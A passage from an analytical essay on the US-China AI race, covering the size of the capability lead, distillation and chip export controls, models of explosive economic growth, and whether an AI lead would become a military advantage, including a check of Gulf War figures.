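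Much of the disagreement also comes from timing, because the gap shrinks when a Chinese laboratory releases a good model and grows when an American one does. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching some abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. Five months later, the headlines were about China falling behind. An American lead of six or seven months in public models fits most of the evidence from both periods. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should expect Chinese systems to match the abilities of today's strongest American system in about six months. Daniel Remler of CNAS thinks the relative measure is a distraction. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises his argument that Washington should judge how dangerous Chinese systems are in absolute terms. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack is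 dangerous even if an American model is better.

### Copying, theft and chips

The American lead of half a year is surprisingly small given a 16-fold advantage in compute. IFP calculates from past trends that this advantage alone should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months by copying. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the relation between compute and capability is roughly logarithmic, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Either halving American compute or doubling China's would then shorten the lead by only about three months. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind IFP's figure for copying scarce, and the figure could easily be off by several months.

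The main form of copying is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had conducted about 16 million such exchanges with Claude. MiniMax conducted roughly 13 million of them, mostly to learn how Claude writes software. ChinaTalk also describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

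ChinaTalk prefers to describe Chinese laboratories as "drafting", like a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They benefit from following even when they take nothing improperly, because they can read about which methods worked and buy specialised training data a few months later at a fraction of the price. No American measure against distillation would end these savings.

American companies have recently made distillation harder. They now hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models produce before an answer, because it is the most valuable part to imitate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have reduced the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. Both companies are assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers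 to find ways around its safeguards. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, is the hardest to protect because customers have to see the code and can run it to check whether it works.

Theft of a model's weights, the internal numbers set in training, would do more damage than distillation because the thief would have the original model rather than an imitation. The lead on that model would fall to zero, although the thief would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one. The effect of the poor laboratory security that worries Aschenbrenner is hard to measure in months of lead, because a successful theft may never be discovered. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US Commerce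 Department removed weights from its export control list in November 2026. This probably weakens security only slightly, because a licence requirement can stop companies from sending weights abroad but does not prevent spies from stealing them.

The same rule, which the department released on 16 November and put into force three days later, closed a large gap in the chip controls. American law already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent them in a Malaysian data centre. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", export law's measure of computing power. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries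 of Chinese parents. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, with an exemption for American companies that report every month. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner later rents them to a Chinese customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The threshold of twelve million units equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Based on Epoch's estimates of training compute, 750 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need a bit over four months to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, and more than fifty years to train Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, though Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative. The threshold therefore blocks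 frontier training at any one site. It seems less effective at stopping companies from running finished models, since a company could rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites.

It is too early to tell what effect the rule is having. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to chips, but that was eight days after the rule took effect, and existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS want Washington to restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips, to limit what China can produce for years and not just what it can acquire today.

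The Cipher Brief counters that these controls are losing their effect, since the lead shrank despite them. The lead might have shrunk further without them, though this can't be tested. IFP's calculation also suggests that distillation caused much of the decline.

### Does a lead widen by itself?

Whether a small lead grows, as Aschenbrenner's second premise requires, depends on a contest between feedback and copying. Let *G* be the gap in months. Suppose that the leader's greater resources add *r* months to it each year, that using better AI for research adds a further *fG*, and that copying removes *cG*. The yearly change in the gap is then

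*r* + (*f* − *c*)*G*.

If copying is stronger than feedback, the gap stops growing when it reaches *r*/(*c* − *f*). With *r* = 7, *c* = 1 and no feedback, it settles at seven months, however much richer the leader is. If defences against distillation cut *c* to 0.5, it settles at 14 months. If *f* is equal to or larger than *c*, the gap grows without limit, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an enormous advantage in resources can coexist with a small and steady lead. *GLM-5.3*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that American companies have a commanding lead in resources "but can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

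So far, copying seems to have kept the United States from pulling further ahead. The gap that Epoch AI measured has varied between four and 14 months without steadily widening. The best models have improved at a steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, whereas an intelligence explosion should make progress speed up. Steady progress doesn't prove that AI gives researchers no help, because the help might only be making up for problems that are getting harder, and the index covers only released models.

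The pace of improvement has changed once, in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models had been improving by about 6 points a year on Epoch's index, and the pace then more than doubled. A breakthrough like this might have let the leader pull away, but the new method made everyone faster. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and it scored about 139, compared with about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini four months earlier.

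That history may be a poor guide to the next few years, because two changes favour the leader. Stronger defences slow copying, and AI systems that program well do more to speed up AI research. A laboratory can also use its best model for research while withholding it from customers. The model then speeds up the laboratory's own work but gives followers almost nothing, because they cannot distil a model they cannot access. If a lead began to widen in this way, public test scores would not show it for months. Stokes may have had this sort of problem in mind when he recommended in his CNAS study that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and its key performance thresholds.

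### What is China trying to build?

The leaders of Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talk about AGI openly and often, according to the newsletter High Capacity, as reproduced on the site Personal Learnings. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told his company's conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Their stated ambitions are much like those of their American counterparts, but they have a fraction of the compute.

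The Chinese government sounds different. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a committee of Congress, Kyle Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology. American Affairs likewise says that the most influential view in Chinese policy is perhaps that AI is something like electricity. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, fits this account, since its headline targets are for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

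The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, reads the same plan very differently. It argues that AI Plus added AGI to China's modernisation targets, and that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as inseparable. On this reading, the factories and hospitals that adopt AI pay for better models, which then give them more to adopt. If so, Americans would be seriously mistaken to conclude from China's use of AI in factories that it has lost interest in the frontier.

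Part of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". High Capacity examined a Beijing city policy with the term in its title and found the usual support for computing, data and applications, with no hint of a transformed society. The term is used loosely in English too. An article on China-US Focus by the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying describes an American executive order of 2019 as part of a strategy for leadership in "the AGI domain", although the order's title mentions only artificial intelligence. How often "AGI" occurs in Chinese documents is therefore poor evidence of a race to superintelligence. This objection weakens the Jamestown Foundation's argument about targets more than its argument about the two pillars, since a state can want the best models in the world without believing that they will soon outthink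 everyone.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions embodied AI, according to American Affairs. This is AI that learns by acting in the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. Its Chinese supporters tend to think that ever larger language models will not lead to AGI, and that machines learning from the physical world might. China will have the robots whether or not they are right, but if they are, some of what looks like ordinary factory automation is also work toward AGI.

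Stokes considers four ways of interpreting Chinese policy and concludes that it is a messy, unfinished mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* agrees that Chinese companies are pursuing different goals, but notes that they are also rushing to build world-class models. This seems the best reading of the public evidence. It could miss a secret state programme, which would leave few traces in policy documents, but a programme large enough to compete at the frontier would need chips that China is visibly short of.

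If China is holding back, cost may also be a reason. As long as a follower can reach the frontier six months late for a small part of the cost, paying to be first makes little sense, and the money does more good in factories. That changes if AI starts to improve so fast that six months is a large gap, or if copying stops working. The United States is now trying to stop the copying. Better defences against distillation and tighter limits on rented chips should lengthen the American lead, but they also remove China's cheap alternative to a frontier programme of its own. Beijing could respond by settling for second place, or by putting state resources behind Huawei's chips and a few chosen laboratories. In the second case, both countries would be in the race that American officials have described for years.

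## Could superintelligence let one economy outgrow the other?

Superintelligence could let one economy outgrow the other if it raised one country's growth to tens of percent a year and the other country needed many years to copy the methods behind it. Economists disagree by a factor of ten or more about how fast growth could become. The speed of copying matters just as much, because a follower that reaches the same growth rate a year or two late stops falling further behind.

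The Trump administration expects AI to change America's position. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) contrasts the past 25 years, when many developing nations grew faster than the richest ones, with a coming "profound economic transformation in the United States". The AI chapter of the administration's annual economic report, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more cautious. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that machines able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but leaves that possibility out of its analysis.

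### Why growth might speed up

A modern economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and educate people. If a country keeps adding machines but not workers, each new machine adds less output than the last. AI that could do any job, with robots for the physical ones, would remove this limit. A company could run as many copies of a trained AI worker as it had chips for. Companies would spend the income from this work on more AI workers, which would produce more output. Some of these workers would do research that made all the others more productive.

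Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the first part of this argument into a standard growth model:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*Y* is yearly output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers, human or artificial, and *K* is capital, such as buildings and machines. The exponents mean that 10 percent more workers add about 7 percent to output, and 10 percent more capital adds about 3 percent. Doubling both doubles output. In an ordinary economy investment increases only *K*, but with AI workers it increases *L* as well. If technology stands still and wear and tear is small, their result for the long-run growth rate *g* can be rearranged as

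*g* = 0.3 × *s* × (150,000 / *c*)^0.7

where *s* is the share of output that the country invests and *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI worker as productive as an average person. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* at about $15,000, by taking a best guess at how much computation a human brain does and pricing it at 2023 hardware costs. An economy that invests a fifth of its output would then grow by 30 percent a year, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth.

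The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. Their source's high-end figure is ten times larger, which would raise *c* to $150,000 and cut growth to 6 percent. But they expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in eight years. They leave out the cost of robots, and a welding robot costs about $100,000. They also calculate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force.

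Research adds a second feedback. Good ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25 percent. But if a country can buy more of every input, doubling them all doubles output directly, and the better technology brings the total increase to a factor of 2.5. Each round of investment then funds a larger one, so growth keeps getting faster. A similar loop may have operated for most of history, as more food supported more people and more people had more ideas, until families in rich countries began having fewer children around 1900. AI workers would restart that loop because their numbers would not depend on births. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and warn against confidence in the number.

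### From growth rates to a gap

The American economy is about 1.6 times as large as China's at market exchange rates. (China's is already the larger one after adjusting for lower prices there.) Suppose that the United States grows by 30 percent a year and China by 5 percent. The ratio between them is then multiplied by 1.30/1.05, or 1.24, every year, and it reaches ten to one after 8.6 years. Slower growth takes far longer to produce the same gap:

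| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Years from 1.6 to 1 until 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 39 |
| 13% | 5% | 25 |
| 30% | 5% | 8.6 |
| 100% | 5% | 2.8 |

At 30 percent annual growth, the arithmetic therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim in Situational Awareness that the leader's GDP "would trounce those behind" within a decade. If China grew at that rate instead, its economy would match that of the United States in a little over two years and be ten times as large after 13 years.

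All of these figures assume that the follower never speeds up. If China reached the same 30 percent growth two years after the United States, the ratio would rise from 1.6 to roughly 2.5, a factor of 1.24 squared, and then stop rising. With a delay of six months, close to most estimates of the present lead in AI models, it would rise to about 1.8.

Even a ten-to-one economic lead gives a country less power than the ratio suggests. In the mid-1990s the American economy was about ten times as large as China's at market exchange rates, and the United States still could not dictate to China. A lead that a country gains in eight years with automated factories could be more dangerous than one it inherited, but the danger would come from what it built with the extra output.

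### When growth itself accelerates

Constant growth rates understate the argument, because the research feedback makes growth rise over time. A simple curve with this property is

*Y* = 1/(*T* − *t*)

where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Four years before *T* the economy is growing at a rate of 25 percent a year, and three months before *T* the rate is 400 percent a year.

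If a follower stays exactly one year behind on the same curve, the leader's relative lead in output still grows. Four years before the leader's *T*, the leader's output is 1.25 times the follower's. Three months before *T*, it is five times the follower's.

No real economy can reach *T*, because construction takes time and the Earth has only so much land and energy. The gap between the two economies depends on how fast growth becomes before these limits slow it. As with AI capability, the gap is the factor by which the leader grows during the follower's delay, setting aside any initial difference in size. If output can at most double in a year, a follower one year behind never trails by more than two to one. For a six-month delay to produce a tenfold gap, the leader's economy would have to grow tenfold in six months. Software might improve that quickly, but it is much harder to imagine steel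 or electricity production growing that fast.

### Davidson's route to economic dominance

Tom Davidson wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone. He sets aside the possibility that frightened rivals would use force to stop it.

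His starting point is that under hyperbolic growth a bigger economy grows faster, even with the same technology. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the American economy starts out growing at 5 percent a year, then China's, at five-eighths the size, would start at about 3.1 percent. The American economy would be ten times the size of China's in a little under 19 years.

Countries that trade freely share inputs and ideas, so they grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

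Davidson thinks an AI lead might take the United States past that mark. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give America about 70 percent. Multiplying America's 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent, so his figure makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between the leader's output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because Britain began from a very small base and produced only about a tenth of the world's output even at its height.

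No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third everywhere, which would leave the leader's share unchanged and its growth on course. He expects a leader to prefer separating gradually, or using the threat of leaving to negotiate a trade deal. But the damage need not be equal. An American economy built on AI would suffer especially badly if it lost foreign chips or China's rare earths.

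Davidson finds copying the most persuasive objection. Besides distilling the leader's models, other countries can buy a new robot and take it apart, or hire people who know how it works. OpenAI made the method behind its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing the model and showing one graph. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by advising German manufacturers on how to build better robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many of those sales and accept a smaller American economy in exchange for a larger share of the world economy.

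He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power, or the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, extending their chip controls until they leave authoritarian countries behind. A bloc led by China could try the same.

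The allied version is most relevant to the present rivalry, and it would require Germany, Japan and South Korea to give up much of their trade with China for years. They might also worry that some members of the bloc would later outgrow the others. Davidson notes that if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together.

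One commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks Davidson overrates leaks. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, no human researcher will know the secrets, so foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it were years ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a good point about laboratories, but it doesn't apply well to products, because anyone who buys a robot can still study it.

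Erdil and Besiroglu recount that from the 1780s to the 1840s Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers carried out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. They use this example to argue that regulation would struggle to prevent explosive growth, but it also shows how hard it is for a leader to keep such growth for itself. Still, Britain was the world's leading industrial power for decades while others copied it, so even a temporary lead can last long enough to matter.

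Davidson adds one way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was briefly far ahead could claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, and others would find nothing left when they caught up. This depends on space industry developing before the lead disappears, and on rivals not intervening.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) compares the effects of feedback and copying by running RAND's model of a leading and a following bloc thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded.

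Those percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. One number in the model sets whether a technology gap shrinks or widens by itself, much like *f* − *c* in the earlier equation for the lead. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 for each run, so more than 60 percent of his runs assumed that gaps widen, as did 96 percent of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. He also assumed that AI can replace human labour completely.

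His comparisons between runs are more useful than the totals. Lengthening the initial lead from three months to two years made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up, so the strength of the feedback mattered more than the head start. He also let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and ability to expand once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 percent of runs with one.

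### The tasks that machines can't do

All of this assumes that growth can reach tens of percent a year in the first place. The main economic objection is that production is a chain of different tasks, and the slowest one limits the rest. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write output as

*Y* = *A* × (*X*₁^*ρ* + *X*₂^*ρ* + …)^(1/*ρ*)

where each *X* is the amount of one task that gets done, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They take *ρ* to be negative, which makes every task essential. Take two tasks with *ρ* = −1 and *A* = 1. If the economy does two units of each, output is 1. If AI then does an infinite amount of the first task, output rises to 2 and no further.

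The economist William Baumol described a related effect in 1967. Productivity in farming and manufacturing rose so fast that their products became cheap, and both shrank as a share of the economy as spending shifted to services that were hard to speed up. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and people still earn about two thirds of all income even when almost every task has been automated. Jones gives a real example in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people's productivity has grown far less.

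In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to American history. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but income does not become infinite until about 2060. They call the numbers preliminary. They also relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated, a step they describe as "heroic".

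*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by an investor who heard Jones speak, reports that the fastest scenario in the paper has annual growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. The investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner. These are two people's forecasts, but a tenfold gap between the economies would take 25 years to open under the first and less than nine under the second.

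Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some tasks will resist automation but argue that growth could still be enormous. Suppose that AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free, again with *ρ* = −1. Output rises tenfold because those tasks no longer limit it. It rises tenfold again because everyone who used to do them can move to the remaining 10 percent, making the economy a hundred times as large. That gives 30 percent growth a year if the change takes less than 18 years, but under 10 percent a year if it takes 50.

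The calculation is optimistic, since a laid-off programmer can't immediately become a good nurse or electrician. But it implies that tasks that resist automation don't by themselves prevent explosive economic growth, provided there are few of them and the rest are automated quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

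A superintelligence with good robots might leave very few such tasks. Those left would mostly be tasks that people refuse to hand over, such as judging a criminal trial, and tasks that take a long time no matter who does them, such as testing a drug over five years. The remaining tasks would also differ between countries. If electricity or factory space were the bottleneck, China, even with worse AI, could grow faster than the United States.

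### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, a little under 5 percent, by the average cost saving on them, about 14 percent. This gave a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Jones and Tonetti summarise this as less than 0.1 percentage points a year. They report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

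Neither figure would change the balance between the two countries much. If the United States gained 0.7 percentage points of growth a year for a decade and China gained nothing, the US economy would go from 1.6 to about 1.7 times the size of China's. In a more ambitious case, where AI agents do research and copy themselves, the RAND simulations in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) suggest that an economy could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Even if one country grew at 5.8 percent a year and the other at 2, a tenfold gap would take about 50 years.

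Acemoglu's share of tasks came from studies of what the language models of 2023 could do, and systems have improved a great deal since then. His method is still useful for showing what much faster growth would require. If AI could take over half of all tasks and save half their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25 percent, which is huge but works out to a little over 2 percent a year over a decade. To reach tens of percent a year, AI would have to increase the supply of workers and ideas, which his calculation does not include.

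### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have usually risen by spreading a technology through their economies, regardless of who invented it. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* compares three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to American industry's adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's lead in electronics would make it the dominant economy, but American firms used computers across more of the economy, and Japan fell back. Ding attributes much of the American success to training large numbers of ordinary engineers, who rarely appear in rankings of scientific talent.

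A country with a weaker AI model could gain more output than its rival if more of its economy uses the model. Suppose the best American model raises the output of firms that use it by 30 percent, and a fifth of the American economy uses it. American output rises by 6 percent. If a Chinese model raises output by only 20 percent but half of the Chinese economy uses it, Chinese output rises by 10 percent.

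Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend this point in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to change the layout of their buildings and the way people worked. They also point out that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. On their account, a six-month lead in the laboratory would matter little in a process that takes decades.

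Proponents of explosive growth argue that AI workers would not need a new kind of factory, because companies already know how to give work to remote employees and could do the same with an AI that could do the whole job. They also expect established firms that refused to change to lose customers to new ones staffed mostly by AI. The argument has some merit, especially for software and office work, but it is less convincing for hospitals, power grids and banks, where regulators decide how fast a newcomer may expand and a mistake can kill or ruin people.

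Ding's cases are also a limited guide, because in each of them the follower had time to train engineers and build factories before the technology changed again. If AI made a decade's progress in a year, a country that was good at spreading last year's system might always be installing outdated technology, so it would still get richer but would not close the gap.

### What the figures show so far

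The national accounts show no explosion in growth. American growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers, and Jones still describes it as stable in 2026. US labour productivity has recently grown noticeably faster, but a few good quarters can come from an investment boom or from firms cutting staff, and it will take years to separate AI's contribution. More detailed studies find real but ordinary gains. In 2023, for example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant made call-centre operators 14 percent more productive.

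Forecasts for the next few years therefore differ widely. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* puts several mainstream estimates at roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In its own most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. If that gain took four years, it would add about 7 percent a year, so even an AI company's extreme case for this decade is well below 30 percent a year.

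Investment is a more direct test of the model behind explosive growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers. For a country that invests a fifth of its output, that is 14 percent of GDP. Sytsma estimates that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4 percent of world output, and not all of it was for AI. Spending has been rising fast, but its share of output would have to grow about 35-fold to reach 14 percent. Investors would presumably supply the money if AI workers became as cheap and capable as the model assumes, so the shortfall mainly shows that those workers don't exist yet.

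The figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better, but they can't rule out the other one, because growth on a hyperbolic curve looks ordinary until quite late. An economy growing at 2 percent is 50 years from *T*, and one growing at 5 percent is 20 years away. The figures are also weak evidence about which country would benefit. China's AI Plus plan, with its adoption target for 2027, will be an early test of Ding's thesis. If Chinese productivity then rises faster than American productivity even though China's models are second-best, invention will look less important than Washington believes. The adoption rate alone won't show that, since it can include firms that have only installed a chatbot.

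## Would a lead in AI become a military advantage?

A lead in AI would become a military advantage soonest in cyberattack, because a program is ready to use once it is written. Drones, missiles and ships would take longer because they have to be manufactured, and changing how an army fights might take longest. The country that is behind can use the delay to catch up or find a defence, so a six-month lead might decide a cyber conflict but barely affect a war at sea.

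The advantage could be sudden or gradual. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes both possibilities, drawing on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. A sudden advantage would come from a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever has it first a decisive edge. A gradual one would come from a "systemic shift" in what wins wars. For example, AI might make forces easier to find than to hide, or make many cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones.

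The other three problems Mitre describes could arise even if neither country had a lead. AI might teach nonexperts to make weapons of mass destruction, or it might act on its own outside human control. Rivals might also start a war because of what they believed about each other's AI.

### From a model to a fielded force

To turn an idea into military power, a country has to research, design, test and produce a weapon, train people to use it, and develop a doctrine (an agreed way of fighting with it).

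Superintelligence could speed up research and design the most, since both consist largely of thinking. Research on a new explosive or sensor would still need laboratory experiments. Superintelligence could reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better, but each one would take just as long. Simulation can replace many tests when the physics is well understood, as with air flowing over a wing. It can't replace all of them, because designers don't know exactly how an enemy's secret radar works, and they can be sure that a missile survives a year in salt air only by leaving one there for a year.

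Weapons production depends on mines, machine tools and electricity. AI could keep factories running all night and design weapons that are easier to make, but new plants take time to build. Training would become much easier for autonomous weapons, because whatever one copy of the software learns can be transferred to all the others. The officers who command them would still need practice. A superintelligence could test doctrine in millions of war games, though the results would depend on its assumptions about the enemy.

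The F-35 fighter shows roughly how long each part takes. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2001, the aircraft first flew in 2006, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in 2015. If AI had done the first five years of work in a day, the aircraft would still have needed testing, production and training. These took nine years, but AI would probably have shortened them too, since engineers spent much of that time fixing faulty software and other flaws.

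Peacetime programmes are also slower than they need to be. In 1940 an American company designed and built the first P-51 Mustang fighter in about four months. But the Mustang did not fly in combat until 1942, even with a world war under way. A similar delay today would be longer than the American lead in AI.

An army could update the software on weapons it already owns much sooner than it could build new ones. A missile in storage could get a better program for recognising targets within weeks, if its sensors and computer were good enough. The first military gains from an AI lead would therefore depend heavily on the weapons each country had already built.

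### Checking the Gulf War figures

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. In *Situational Awareness*, he attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights. He says the ground war lasted 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost on the coalition side, and 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost on the Iraqi side.

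Other sources mostly agree with these figures. Carter Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* also gives 100 hours for the ground war, and Jamieson's *The Victor* (2015), a US Air Force history, gives four days. Malkasian puts the Coalition dead at 240, as does Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). The higher number probably includes accidental deaths.

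Biddle's data also allow a rough check of the tank losses. The air campaign destroyed about 48 percent of the original Iraqi tank force, or some 1,850 tanks, and left about 2,000. The Coalition's VII Corps then destroyed up to 1,350 more, for a total of up to about 3,200, not counting tanks destroyed by other units. Malkasian's estimate that bombing destroyed only 20 percent would give a much lower total. VII Corps lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, so a figure of 31 tanks for the whole Coalition is plausible but not confirmed.

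Aschenbrenner's summary is misleading in two ways. The 100 hours followed more than five weeks of bombing, which on Biddle's figures accounts for over half of the destroyed tanks. Aschenbrenner also says the Coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but Biddle finds it clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. In several of the most important battles, however, the numbers were about even or favoured Iraq, and the Coalition still won with hardly any losses.

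### Biddle's explanation

Biddle argues that technology produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis made mistakes that skilled Coalition troops could exploit. If technology alone had been responsible, troops with older equipment should have suffered more. But the US Marines attacked mainly with tanks from the 1960s, which had no thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had modern ones. In exercises in California, a well-drilled American unit that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet T-72 tanks almost always beats visiting units that have the newer M1A1.

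Iraqi incompetence alone does not explain such a one-sided defeat either. Iraq's elite Republican Guard fought back and even counterattacked. Other armies had fought about as badly without losing so completely. The Coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967.

The Guard mistakenly piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were the only features on a flat desert, so they showed the Americans where to aim, and shells went straight through them. The Guard's observation posts also failed to report the approaching American tanks. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to leave their vehicles and take shelter when they heard explosions, and many did so when the ground attack began. At the Battle of 73 Easting, nine American tanks and 12 lighter vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles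 in about 40 minutes.

Biddle tested his explanation with computer simulations of that battle, run by the US Army and a defence research institute. They varied the American technology and two of the Iraqi errors:

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning, as in 1991 | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | about 2 |
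| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

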